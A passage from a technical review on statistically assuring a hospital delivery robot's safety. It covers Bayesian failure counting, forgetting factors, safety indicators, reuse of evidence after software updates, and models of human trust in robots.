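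### Keeping the ordinary Bayesian count

Denney and Pai use Bayes' rule to update the estimated risk of the accident itself. Their example, which uses illustrative numbers, is an aircraft that steers itself along a runway. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position from camera images, and a safety mechanism is supposed to disengage the network when its estimates are unreliable.

The mechanism worked in 24 of 32 flight tests, or 75%. To get aircraft off the runway sooner, the operator then lets the network run longer before disengaging it, and the mechanism fails in 4 of the next 10 operations. Adding the counts gives a new estimate:

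(24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10) ≈ 71%

Denney and Pai put this figure into a model of how an aircraft could leave the side of the runway, together with a new estimate of how often the runway markings are obscured. The calculated risk rises from the approved level of 1.60 per 100,000 taxi operations to 2.39, an increase of 49%. If the operator also delays emergency braking, the risk reaches about 24 per 100,000, roughly 15 times the approved level, possibly before any aircraft has left the runway.

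*Practical drift* is the gradual loss of safety margins through a series of changes. Each change improves performance and causes no visible harm, so people conclude it was safe. To detect the drift, engineers have to keep measuring against the original requirement. Suppose hospital technicians shorten a robot's stopping distance from one metre to half a metre because the robot keeps arriving late. A stop at 60 centimetres still has to count as a violation of the one-metre requirement. Otherwise, the record will improve just as the robot becomes more dangerous.

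However, the ordinary count responds slowly to change. The aircraft's mechanism worked in only 60% of the ten operations after the change, but the estimate is 71% because the 32 earlier tests outnumber the new results. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) identify the underlying assumption that one fixed probability describes behaviour at all times. Under that assumption, old results are as informative as new ones, and a few recent failures are probably bad luck.

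Herd and Heinemann deliberately give up Bayes' rule to get a faster response, so people can't interpret the penalised belief as a probability. The hospital could not compare that belief with its 95% rule for release, or use it to estimate how many patients the robot will injure next year. Denney and Pai's ratio of 1.49 has a probabilistic meaning, provided the model behind it is right.

The hospital can use both approaches, which Herd and Heinemann describe as complementary. It can use a penalty score to decide when someone should look at the robot, and an ordinary count to support the claim in the assurance case. Statisticians can also apply Bayes' rule to a model in which the failure rate can change, instead of assuming fixed behaviour. That gives a faster response and a real probability, but someone has to estimate how often and how suddenly the robot is likely to change.

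### Forgetting old missions

A simpler way to respond faster is to give old results less weight. With a *forgetting factor* of 0.999, the latest mission has a weight of 1, the one before it 0.999, the one before that 0.999², and so on. However long the robot runs, the weights never add up to more than

1 ÷ (1 − 0.999) = 1,000

The tracker therefore has an effective memory of 1,000 missions. The hospital needs 2,995 clean missions to support its target with 95% classical confidence, so this tracker can never support the claim, even if the robot works for ten years without a hazardous failure. If the total weight counts as the number of clean missions, the choice of factor has these effects:

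| Forgetting factor | Effective memory | Missions after a change until half the weight is on new behaviour | Highest possible confidence in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 63% |
| 0.9997 | 3,333 | 2,310 | 96% |

A factor of 0.9997 can support the target, but only after about 7,600 clean missions, because older missions lose weight as new ones are added. After a sudden change, the new behaviour also takes 58 days to make up half the weight.

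*Incremental Roseland* (2026), a paper on a method for analysing data streams, describes the same trade-off between noisy estimates from a short memory and outdated estimates from a long one. It also calculates that unequal weights lose less precision than they appear to when estimating an average. By that calculation, a factor of 0.999 gives the precision of about 2,000 equally weighted missions, which is still too few to support the hospital's claim.

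Forgetting old evidence can also change an estimate when no new evidence has arrived. *Continuous Management of Machine Learning-Based Application Behavior* (2023) divides time into windows and carries part of the evidence from each one into the next. In its example, a model ends a window with a Beta distribution whose parameters are 110 for success and 2 for failure, an expected success rate of 98%. Keeping 10% of the evidence would reduce the parameters to 11 and 0.2, but the second stops at 1, so the next window starts with 11 and 1. The expected success rate therefore drops to 92%, although no new failures have occurred.

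*Bayesian Basin Tracking* (2026), a study of changing physical systems, warns that a tracker that forgets too quickly overreacts to every small change. Its method therefore combines forgetting with a test. When new results arrive, the tracker compares how well two models predict them: one built from the accumulated history, and one that starts again with almost no assumptions. It discards the history only if the second model predicts them clearly better. For the hospital, this would preserve a long clean record in normal times and still allow a quick reset after a sudden change.

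The simplest arrangement is to keep every mission in the log and run two calculations. The first relies on recent missions and raises alarms. The second supports the safety claim and uses all the missions that still apply to the current robot, which excludes some completed before an update.

### Counting each condition separately

An overall count can also be slow to reveal a problem that occurs in only one condition. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, tested a detector on pictures taken from cars. The detector found 65% of the 24,650 people in the pictures overall and 65% of those in clear daylight, but only 5 of the 22 in fog at dawn or dusk.

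The method keeps a separate opinion for each situation, then combines them, weighted by how often each situation occurs. If the software estimates an 80% probability of fog, a missed person adds 0.8 of a failure to the count for fog and 0.2 to the count for no fog. The combined estimate for the detector is still 65%, but its uncertainty is 21 times that of a single pooled count because some situations have little data.

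The detector found only 5 of the 22 people in the foggy pictures. If it could find 65% of people in fog, a result this low would occur less than once in 10,000 such tests, assuming independent results. Herd and colleagues treat the foggy pictures mainly as a case of too little data, but the result is already a good reason to keep the car off the road in fog while engineers collect more pictures.

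For the hospital robot, separate counts for quiet corridors and visiting hours would allow a similarly limited response, but the results have to be labelled correctly. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labelled results from clear daylight as fog, the detector appeared to work better in fog than it actually did.

### Responding to a fall

The possible responses range from small restrictions to grounding every robot. Ratiu and colleagues mention lowering the speed, keeping vehicles out of certain areas and changing maintenance intervals. They add that engineers should look for the cause of each violation, because the right response depends on it. For the hospital, the main options are:

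- **Restrict the robot.** If late detections rise only during visiting hours, the hospital can run the robot more slowly at those times or stop using it then. The other deliveries continue.
- **Call a person.** A technician can accompany the robot or take over when it reports doubt. This works only if someone is available and can react in time.
- **Stop it.** If the wrapper fails to stop for a patient, the robot should stay at its dock until someone finds out why. Nurses then have to carry the medicines.
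- **Retrain it.** New training pictures may cure a weakness such as missing people on the floor. This takes time, so the hospital needs one of the other responses meanwhile, and the retrained robot needs new evidence.

The time an operator has to act depends on the size of the fleet. A robot that makes 40 deliveries a day, with 1 hazardous failure per 500 deliveries, has a hazardous failure about every 12 days. A fleet of 100 such robots has about eight a day, so its operator needs to act within hours.

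*Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Diemert, 2026) describes a method called ENTRUST, in which engineers write most of the assurance case in advance and leave gaps for evidence about each new configuration. When the system changes its own settings, it automatically runs the necessary checks and fills the gaps. Diemert's own method, Certus, lets an assessor express confidence in phrases such as "very high belief" instead of exact numbers, and make that confidence depend on an indicator's current value.

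### Avoiding false alarms and constant switching

An indicator with a short window will often cross its limit by chance. Denney and Pai set a limit of 2 failures in 10 operations for the aircraft's safety mechanism. A mechanism that still worked 75% of the time, as in the flight tests, would exceed this limit in 47% of windows.

Herd and Heinemann suggest a *minimum evidence window*, which means acting only when a fall persists for a set time or number of observations. Suppose the hospital checks late detections daily and slows the robot down if there are more than 4 in the day's 40 missions. It could require one such day, or several in a row:

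| Bad days in a row before the robot slows down | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a doubling of late detections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 days | 3 days |
| 2 | 15 months | 10 days |
| 3 | 26 years | 30 days |

Requiring two days of evidence looks best here because it avoids most false alarms and still allows a reaction within a couple of weeks. An event that is dangerous in itself, such as the robot driving into a patient, should prompt a reaction the first time it happens.

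The window alone doesn't prevent the robot from switching between full and reduced speed, because the speed restriction affects the indicator. A slower robot has more time to notice people, so late detections fall and the hospital restores full speed. But the fault is still there, so late detections rise and the robot slows down again. The hospital should therefore restore full speed only after someone has found and corrected the cause, or after the robot has passed tests at full speed in an empty corridor.

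### How indicators fail

**Correlated windows.** Herd and Heinemann assume that windows are independent and leave correlation to future work. At ten frames per second, a window lasts one second. If a parked van hides every cone for three seconds, three windows in a row consist entirely of violations, and the simple penalty rule above would reduce belief from 96% to less than 1%. Good results can be overcounted in the same way, since an hour of driving gives 36,000 frames, many of them nearly identical. Counting each group of cones or each encounter with a person only once would give evidence that is closer to independent.

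Indicators can stay within their limits simply because new data has stopped arriving, for example when the robot's logging software breaks or nobody has updated the injury count for months. The display should therefore show the date and number of observations behind each indicator, and Herd and Heinemann suggest increasing the uncertainty as evidence ages. They also recommend separate sub-claims for leading and lagging indicators, because the same event could otherwise count twice, first as a near miss and later in the injury statistics.

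Many dashboards mark an indicator green when it is within its limit, which gives the supplier a reason to move the limit. Raising the limit for late detections from 16 to 30 in 200 missions would stop the occasional false alarm, but it would also reduce the chance of catching a doubling in the rate of late detections within 200 missions from 79% to about 1%. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that people can manipulate even quantitative measures of confidence to create an illusion of rigour. The hospital should agree the limits before release and require a written reason for every change, approved by someone who does not work for the supplier.

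Ratiu and colleagues propose meta-SPIs, which monitor the indicators themselves. One counts injuries and other losses that occurred without warning from a leading indicator. Another checks whether new violations occur before the safety staff have finished analysing the previous ones, a sign that the staff can no longer keep up. A third checks whether violations continue after the hospital restricts the robot. If they do, the hospital should tighten the restriction or withdraw the robot.

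## Reusing evidence after an update or a move

Suppose the hospital robot has completed 2,000 missions without a hazardous failure. According to conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), an assessor who was 80% sure beforehand that its failure rate was at most 1 in 10,000 can now be at least 96% confident that it meets its target of 1 in 1,000. Then the supplier installs new navigation software, or the robot moves to another hospital. The robot completed those missions with the old software in the original hospital, so the assessor has to decide how much they still count as evidence.

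Keeping the whole record can hide a bad update. Suppose the new software causes 2 hazardous failures per 1,000 missions, twice the limit. It still has a 37% chance of completing its first 500 missions without a hazardous failure. An assessor who added those 500 missions to the old 2,000 would report 97% confidence, but the 500 alone support only 86%.

If the assessor discards the record and is equally sure of the new design, confidence returns to 80%. The robot then needs another 1,731 clean missions to reach 95%, which is more than it completes between monthly updates.

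The general safety standard IEC 61508 comes close to this second policy. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) say in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* that it accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. They find this too strict, because small changes rarely ruin a system's reliability. The old record is still relevant, but it is hard to calculate how much less relevant it has become.

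### The "no worse than before" assumption

One answer comes from Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. Their example is a self-driving car that has driven in a city through autumn and winter and now faces spring and summer. They count failures per scenario, meaning a short sequence of events in traffic. The assessor states three beliefs:

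- The assessor is 80% sure that the winter failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000.
- The assessor is equally sure of the same limit for summer.
- The assessor is 90% sure that the summer rate is no higher than the winter rate. The main reason is that 14% of winter scenarios are difficult, because of rain or darkness for example, compared with 9% in summer.

Many combinations of probabilities for the two rates fit these beliefs. As in ordinary CBI, the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence in the claim that the summer rate is at most 1 in 1,000.

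The paper reports that the lowest confidence after 200 clean summer scenarios is 84.4% without any winter record and 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. It estimates that the 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones and that further winter driving adds little.

The two percentages appear to be too high. Without a winter record, the method should give 82.7%, the same as ordinary CBI. The paper omits its proof, but Salako and colleagues had already published a formula for the same three beliefs. That formula gives 84.7% instead of 89.9%, and makes 1,000 winter scenarios worth about 160 summer ones. Old evidence still counts for only a fraction of new evidence, so the main conclusion holds.

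### Why the gain levels off

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues change only the setting and leave software updates to later work. The earlier formula covers both, because A and B can be two settings or two versions of a system. For the hospital robot's new software, with the same three beliefs, the worst case consists of four possibilities:

| Prior probability | Failure rate of the old version | Failure rate of the new version | Chance of 2,000 clean missions with the old version |
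|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 82% |
| 10% | Zero | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 100% |
| 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 14% |
| 10% | Every mission fails | 1 in 10,000 | 0% |

The new version meets its target in the first and last rows. Bayes' rule gives

lowest confidence = (0.7 × 0.82) ÷ (0.7 × 0.82 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.14) ≈ 83%

The old record makes it unlikely that both versions are bad. It is not evidence against the possibility that the old version was perfect and the update spoiled it, because a perfect old version would also have a clean record. That doubt started at 10%, and only missions with the new version can reduce it.

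| Clean missions with the old version | Lowest confidence in the new version | Clean missions the new version needs for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 1,731 |
| 1,000 | 82% | 1,568 |
| 2,000 | 83% | 1,472 |
| 5,000 | 81% | 1,672 |
| 20,000 | 49% | 3,330 |

The 2,000 old missions therefore save the hospital about 260 new ones, or six days. Beyond about 2,200 old missions, more old evidence lowers the result, because a very long clean record suggests that the old version was perfect, and in this worst case a perfect old version is always followed by a bad new one.

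None of the three stated beliefs excludes this, although nobody believes it and Salako and colleagues expect readers to object. They advise the assessor to look for further beliefs that the evidence supports, for example that an update is equally likely to be an improvement whether the old version was good or bad. Adding this belief weakens the effect but does not remove it.

Old evidence can help much more when the assessor is more confident at the start. In one of their examples, a self-driving car moves to a new city, and the assessor is 90% sure that the car meets its design goal and 95% sure that the new city is no worse. Without the old record, the car needs 75.5 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as an average human driver. With the most helpful old record, about 460 million miles, their formula reduces this to about 17 million.

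### Justifying the assumption

For the hospital robot, the result depends mostly on how sure the assessor is that the update made nothing worse:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Lowest confidence in the target after 2,000 old missions | Clean missions the new version needs for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 2,272 |
| 90% | 83% | 1,472 |
| 95% | 90% | 863 |
| 99% | 95% | 53 |

A supplier would like to claim a 99% chance that an update has not made its robot worse. Salako and colleagues suggest basing this figure on how often similar changes have made similar systems worse. To support 99% at 95% classical confidence, the supplier would need 299 comparable updates, none of which made a robot worse. Few suppliers will have such a record. If one update in 20 made a robot worse, the estimate is only 95%.

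Some changes support a stronger safety argument than the robot's operating history does. If the supplier adds an independent sensor that can only stop the robot, the new version should fail hazardously only in situations where the old one did too, whatever the old failure rate was. Some doubt remains, because an added safety device occasionally causes a new problem.

A move to an easier setting can also justify high confidence. Suppose 5% of missions at the new hospital take place during visiting hours, instead of 10%. At the failure rates used earlier, the overall rate falls from 0.85 to about 0.68 per 1,000 missions. The argument fails if the new hospital has glass doors that the sensor can't detect, because then the failure rate in quiet corridors also changes.

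Better test results for one component do not by themselves show that the whole robot is safer. Suppose new navigation software makes 2 hazardous errors per 1,000 missions instead of 4. If the safety wrapper stopped 90% of the old software's errors but stops only half of the new software's, hazardous failures rise from 0.4 to 1 per 1,000 missions.

An assessor who is certain that the new version is better still should not reuse the old version's probabilities as the prior for the new one. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, show that this gives results that are too optimistic. Suppose there was an 80% chance that the old version's failure rate was 1 in 10,000 missions and a 20% chance that it was 1 in 100. The update leaves the lower rate unchanged and reduces the higher one to 2 in 1,000, which still misses the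 target. After 500 clean missions with the new version, an assessor who reuses the old probabilities is 99.8% confident that the robot meets the target. The correct figure is 91%, because a partly repaired fault is less likely than the original fault to cause a failure in 500 missions.

### Confidence bootstrapping

Whatever the assessor assumes, the new version needs missions of its own, and the robot may hurt someone during them. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes this problem for cars: only large-scale deployment can resolve the uncertainty that hinders it.

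A common approach is to start with a few robots for a short time, use their record to justify a larger deployment, and repeat. In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) calculate how fast such a deployment can grow. Their measure of safety is the probability that the next stage will pass without an accident, which is easier to establish than a very low failure rate over the system's whole life.

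The assessor needs a prior probability that the system has no fault that could cause an accident. Given that probability and a number of clean missions, the method finds the lowest probability that a further period will also be clean. The result depends only on how long the future period is compared with the past one:

| Required probability of a clean next stage | Prior needed for a next stage as long as the record so far | Prior needed for one 3 times as long | Prior needed for one 10 times as long |
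|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 67% | 80% | 86% |
| 95% | 82% | 90% | 93% |
| 99% | 96% | 98% | 99% |

Suppose the hospital has 12 robots, each making 40 deliveries a day. The hospital is 90% sure that the new software has no dangerous fault, and it wants a 95% probability that each unsupervised stage will be clean. Each stage can then have three times as many missions as all the earlier stages combined. Robots that don't have the new software yet keep running the old version.

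| Stage | Robots with the new software | Days | Missions | Clean missions so far | Allowed in the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with a technician alongside | 1 | 5 | 200 | 200 | 600 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 600 | 800 | 2,400 |
| 3 | 12 | 5 | 2,400 | 3,200 | 9,600 |
| 4 | 12 | 20 | 9,600 | 12,800 | 38,400 |

All 12 robots have the new software from the eleventh day. If the 90% is justified, the probability of a hazardous failure across all stages combined is at most 10%, however long they last, because software without a dangerous fault never causes such a failure.

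The belief behind this schedule is much stronger than the engineering goal of 1 failure in 10,000 missions. A robot that only just met that goal would have a 21% chance of a hazardous failure in stage 3 alone. Bishop and colleagues think a high probability of having no dangerous fault is plausible for a simple, well-verified safety monitor in a controlled environment, such as a factory or mine, but not for a car on public roads, where the method suits only early operation. A hospital corridor is somewhere in between.

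Fleet growth also uses up the allowance faster. In one of their examples, five vehicles operate without an accident for two years, which justifies another ten years at the same fleet size. If production then adds ten vehicles a month, the same allowance lasts only about ten months. If production instead starts at three vehicles a month and rises to ten a month after a year, the allowance never falls below 15 months.

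A single accident ends the schedule, because it proves that the system has a fault. An update restarts it unless the supplier can show that the change did not reduce safety. Bishop and colleagues have not yet worked out how to combine their method with an uncertain claim that the new version is no worse than the old one, which a hospital with monthly updates would need to do.

The idea is older than self-driving cars. In *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014) offered it as a hypothesis about why aircraft certification works. Flight tests might provide 1,000 flights, whereas all the aircraft of one type may eventually make a billion. The tests cannot support a claim about a billion flights, but they may support one about the first six months with a small fleet. Experience from those six months then supports a claim about the next six,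 with a larger fleet. The calculation comes from a 2013 paper by Strigini and Povyakalo. Rushby and colleagues proposed asking certifiers whether they find this explanation plausible and what probabilities they would assign.

### Which claims an update affects

Before starting stage 1, the supplier must find out which parts of the assurance case the update has weakened. This is easier if engineers prepared for it when they wrote the case. In the framework that Abeywickrama and colleagues propose, engineers link each claim to the model or test that supports it and record what it would cost to reproduce that evidence. During operation, a monitor reopens a claim if one of its assumptions fails or if confidence in it drops below a set level, such as 95%.

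When an update arrives, engineers collect the list of changes, the logs, any incident reports and the reopened claims. They use the links to sort the claims, then choose between a new proof, a simulation and a manual review for each one that is invalid or uncertain, in an order set by cost and importance for safety. Suppose the hospital robot's new navigation software takes corners faster:

| Part of the case | Status | New evidence | Cost |
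|---|---|---|---|
| The wrapper stops the robot whenever the sensor reports a person too close | Valid | None required, but the model checker can run again | Minutes |
| Only navigation errors can injure someone | Uncertain, because a fast turn might throw off a load | Hazard review | An afternoon |
| The sensor reports the person in time after at least 75% of errors | Uncertain, because the errors may be different | 100 provoked errors | Two days |
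| At most 1 hazardous navigation error per 1,000 legs | Invalid, because the estimate was for the old software | Simulation, then staged operation | Weeks |

The cheapest checks can come first here, but the sensor test has to come before any deliveries on the wards, whatever it costs, because the wrapper is the main protection if the new software is worse.

The links include only the dependencies that someone thought of. If the new software shares a processor with the wrapper and slows it down, the wrapper may stop the robot too late, yet the first row still shows "valid". According to a survey that Abeywickrama and colleagues cite, such analyses are more often too pessimistic and cause unnecessary work.

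The supplier should also keep the old version ready. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes a scheme in which a robot stores earlier versions of each skill and returns to the previous one if the new one performs worse. The comparison covers success rate, time taken, retries, rule violations, anomalies and how often the robot had to recover from a problem. Going back also lets the hospital count the 2,000 clean missions in full again, because they are direct evidence about the old version, provided the corridors and the rest of the robot have not changed.

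### When a changed robot is the same robot

After enough updates, people may reasonably ask whether the hospital still has the robot it approved. Ferrario (2025), in *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, bases the answer on what a system does and how well it keeps its commitments. An AI system remains the same between two dates if it meets three conditions:

- It has the same function, such as delivering medicines.
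- It has the same trustworthiness profile, which is the list of capabilities it must maintain, such as "accuracy above 90%".
- Its overall level of trustworthiness is the same on both dates.

The level can be coarse. In Ferrario's simplest example, it is 1 if accuracy is at least 90%, 0.5 if accuracy is between 70 and 90%, and 0 below that. A system can therefore get new software and remain the same system, provided it stays in the same band. Conversely, if too many of the hospital robot's deliveries move into visiting hours, it misses its target and may no longer be the same system by this definition, even though none of its parts have changed.

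Ferrario describes two hospitals that buy identical copies of a tool for finding bone fractures. One retrains its copy often on varied, carefully chosen images, while the other does so rarely and without proper checks. The copies become different systems, so a good record at the first hospital should not reassure a patient at the second. This conclusion agrees with the statistics of transferring evidence.

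The definition is less useful for deciding whether to transfer the evidence. To determine whether the updated hospital robot is the same system, the assessor has to know whether it still meets its safety threshold, which the old record was supposed to help establish. The bands can also group together robots with importantly different failure rates. Robots with 0.1 and 0.9 hazardous failures per 1,000 missions both meet the target and could count as the same system, but the record of one would be a poor guide to the other.

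*Governable Individuals* (2026) instead bases a learning robot's identity on a fixed set of commitments, including its purpose, its forbidden actions and the limits of its authority. The robot can learn new skills within these commitments without becoming a different individual, whereas an identity based on the exact software would end with the first update. With fixed commitments, people can still establish who authorised a robot, and for what, after years of learning. But the commitments are not evidence of safety, because a robot could keep them and still become worse at detecting patients.

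The hospital can use a different label for each purpose. A permanent identity for each robot lets investigators follow its history and find out who was responsible for it. The safety calculation uses the software version and conditions logged for each mission. Salako and Muhammad describe logs this detailed for a self-driving car's safety monitor, including the type of road, the weather and the range of speeds. An assessor can use such a log to select the missions that still apply after a change and decide how much weight to give the rest.

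## Modelling the trust that people and other robots place in a robot

A robot can meet every threshold in its definition and still be involved in an accident because of how people use it. A porter who has watched the hospital robot stop a hundred times may rely on it too much and push a bed across its path without looking. A nurse who saw the same robot hit a trolley in its first week may rely on it too little, carrying urgent medicines by hand and leaving the ward short of staff.

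Trust is *calibrated* when it matches the robot's trustworthiness for a given task. In the sensor test, the robot stopped in time after 95 of 100 provoked errors. Someone who expects it to stop about 95 times in 100 has calibrated trust, someone who expects 100 over-trusts it, and someone who expects 50 under-trusts it. Calibrated trust in an untrustworthy robot is low, so calibrating trust is a different aim from gaining it.

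### Trust as a belief about trustworthiness

*Trust should correspond to Trustworthiness* (Centeio Jorge, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2021) formally defines appropriate trust. One party's trust in another is its belief about the other's trustworthiness, and the trust is *appropriate* when that belief is accurate. In a team, trust also has to be mutual, so the robot's beliefs about the person should be accurate too.

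One example is a car that a person drives by following the software's instructions, but the software takes over in dangerous situations. To decide when to take over, the software needs beliefs about how well this person drives and whether they will follow an instruction. People are less likely to follow instructions from a system they distrust, so the software also needs a belief about the person's belief in the software. The formalism therefore contains nested beliefs, such as "the robot believes that the nurse believes that the robot will stop".

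Centeio Jorge and colleagues calculate the robot's trust in a person as a weighted sum of beliefs about the person's ability, benevolence and integrity, but they don't specify the weights or how closely a belief has to match the truth. They had not tested the formalism on people. Their formula for over-trust appears to be wrong, because it compares the robot's belief about its own trustworthiness with its belief about the person's. By that formula, a good robot working with a careless person would over-trust that person even if it knew exactly how careless they were.

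They suggest that a robot could calibrate a person's trust by changing either its trustworthiness or only how the person perceives it. The second option is risky because a robot could gain a nurse's trust this way without getting better at detecting patients.

### A logic of competence and willingness

Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik (2019), in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems*, define trust precisely enough for a computer to check some statements about it. They treat people and robots as players in a game. In each state, every player chooses an action and chance determines what happens next. Each player has goals, and an intention that determines how it chooses its actions. Each player sees only part of the situation, so it assigns probabilities to the rest, including the other players' intentions.

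The logic distinguishes *competence trust*, which concerns whether the other player is able to do the task, from *disposition trust*, which concerns whether it is willing. Willingness is a technical term here and doesn't imply that a robot wants anything. It depends on how likely the task is to succeed under the least helpful intention the robot might adopt. A typical formula, in words, is "the nurse trusts the robot's willingness to deliver the medicine on time with probability at least 0.9".

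Suppose the hospital robot can either deliver first or recharge first, and the nurse thinks there is an 80% chance that the corridor is clear. The chances of an on-time delivery are:

| The robot's intention | Corridor clear | Corridor blocked | Weighted by the nurse's beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver first | 99% | 60% | 91% |
| Recharge first | 70% | 20% | 60% |

Competence trust uses the best intention available to the robot, so it is 91% and exceeds the threshold of 90%. Disposition trust uses the worst intention the robot might adopt, so it is 60% and the formula is false. If the supplier programs the robot never to recharge while it carries medicine, disposition trust rises to 91%, although the robot gains no new abilities.

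This calculation assumes that the nurse knows which intentions the robot might adopt. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this may be unrealistic and describe an alternative that uses the observer's expectations. If the nurse expects the robot to recharge first on one mission in four, the figure is 0.75 × 91% + 0.25 × 60%, or about 83%.

The logic can also express over-trust. In an example from an earlier paper with the same title, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017) check whether Alice's trust in an investor, Bob, exceeds an agency's rating of him. For the hospital robot, the rating would have to come from tests and operating records, because the logic describes what people believe and provides no evidence about the robot.

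Huang and colleagues prove that checking these formulas is *undecidable* in general, meaning that no program can give the right answer for every model and formula. This holds even for formulas about one player's beliefs. The players remember everything they have observed, so their beliefs can depend on an ever-growing history.

Some restricted problems are solvable. A program can check a formula that covers only a fixed number of steps, such as the nurse's next ten deliveries, although the time required may grow exponentially with the size of the model. Some long-run questions about a single player's trust are also decidable, and a narrow class of questions about whether a player eventually becomes certain can be answered quickly. Huang and colleagues expect that letting players forget old experiences would make checking possible more generally. They leave the software to future work, and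 anyone who used it would still have to find out what probabilities real nurses have in mind.

### Estimating a person's trust over time

A robot can estimate one person's trust from what it observes, instead of reasoning about all possible beliefs. A well-known early method is *OPTIMo*, which Xu and Dudek introduced in 2015. *Trust-based Multi-Robot Symbolic Motion Planning with a Human-in-the-Loop* (2018) explains that OPTIMo treats trust as a hidden quantity in a dynamic Bayesian network, which has a copy of its variables for each moment in time. Trust at one moment depends on trust at the moment before.

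*Trust-Aware Planning* (2021) lists four inputs to the method:

- whether the robot performed its task well (0 or 1)
- whether the person intervened (0 or 1)
- whether the person reported that their trust had fallen, stayed the same or risen (−1, 0 or +1)
- the person's own rating of their trust, from 0 to 1

A simplified version with only two levels of trust shows how an update works. Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that a nurse trusts it, and she then takes over the controls. Assume that nurses who trust the robot do this on 5% of missions and nurses who don't do it on 40%. By Bayes' rule, the estimate becomes

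(0.7 × 0.05) ÷ (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.40) ≈ 23%

The robot then completes its next delivery without trouble. If one distrustful nurse in five regains trust after a good delivery, and nobody loses it, the estimate rises from 23% to about 38% (0.23 + 0.77 × 0.2). However, people also intervene for reasons other than distrust, which weakens this inference. A nurse who takes over because she needs the medicine in a different room may trust the robot completely.

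In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020), Guo and Yang model a person's trust in a robot as a Beta distribution and predict it from the robot's record of successes and failures. Each success adds to the parameter α, each failure adds to β, and the predicted trust is α ÷ (α + β). They estimate the model's parameters separately for each person. The model follows three findings from earlier experiments: a person's current trust depends on their trust a moment earlier, failures usually affect trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes as the person gains experience with the robot.

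Suppose a nurse starts with α = 6 and β = 4, and for her a success counts as 1 and a failure as 4:

| The robot's record | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missions yet | 6 | 4 | 60% |
| 10 successes | 16 | 4 | 80% |
| 10 successes, then 1 failure | 16 | 8 | 67% |
| The same, then 16 more successes | 32 | 8 | 80% |
| 100 successes | 106 | 4 | 96% |
| 100 successes, then 1 failure | 106 | 8 | 93% |

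An early failure lowers this nurse's trust in the robot by 13 percentage points, while the same failure after 100 successes lowers it by about 3. Assessors use the same kind of distribution to estimate a sensor's success rate, but here the extra weight on failures describes how the nurse reacts and is not evidence that the robot is likely to fail again.

*Trust Calibration and Trust Respect* (2021) summarises a test of the model on existing data from 39 people who worked with four drones in a simulated surveillance mission. The model's root-mean-square error, a typical size for its mistakes, was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is accurate enough to distinguish a nurse with 60% trust from one with 93%, but not to detect a difference of a few percentage points.

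People differ in whether a robot's failures affect their trust more than its successes do. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) fitted trust models to data from 51 people who supervised an autonomous robotic system. About 59% were "ambivalent", 33% "pessimistic" and 8% "optimistic". The study's comparison of symmetric and asymmetric responses suggests that ambivalent people respond about equally to good and bad performance. If so, a model that always gives failures extra weight would fit only the pessimistic third well.

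These differences also affect what a robot should do after a mistake. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) tested students on construction-style tasks. Optimistic participants accepted single errors and were mostly indifferent to apologies, while pessimistic participants cared more about seeing the robot correct the error than about its expressions. Participants became less willing to give the robot more work after as few as two errors. The study recommends that a robot ask for human confirmation or switch to a safer mode after repeated errors. This would help even if the robot had misjudged the person's trust.

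Trust can also change for reasons that a record of successes and failures doesn't include. In *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026), which tested 24 people, a responsive robot scored about 16 points higher than a control version on one trust questionnaire and 14 points higher on another. A model like Guo and Yang's would miss this difference unless the responsive robot also failed less often. People are also influenced by their colleagues' opinions. For example, a nurse who has never used a robot may already distrust it because of what happened on another ward. *TIP* (2023) models how trust spreads in teams of several people and robots.

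*Estimating Trust in Human-Robot Collaboration through Behavioral Indicators and Explainability* (2026) instead uses machine-learning models to predict people's trust preferences from their body language. The most informative signals differed from person to person. The aim is to let a robot adjust its speed and distance without asking for feedback, but the live version still needs testing. A robot that adjusted its behaviour only to increase trust would eventually cause people to over-trust it. To calibrate trust, the robot would sometimes have to lower it, for example by announcing that one of its sensors was dirty.

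### What the reviewed models have in common

*Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) reviews models that a robot could use to make judgements about trust. *Artificial trust* is the robot's estimate of how trustworthy someone else is, and *natural trust* is its estimate of how much someone trusts the robot. As an example of artificial trust, a robot helping to lay a table might notice that a person often drops plates, carry the plates itself and suggest that the person bring the cutlery.

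A search of three databases for work from 2013 to 2023 produced 1,916 papers. Removing duplicates, reviews and early-access papers left 1,429. The reviewers reduced these to 438 by reading titles and abstracts, then to 101 by examining the papers in more detail. Each paper had to contain a quantitative model of trust and an experiment that validated it, though the agent could be simulated. The reviewers excluded models fitted to data from an earlier user study unless a second study tested them.

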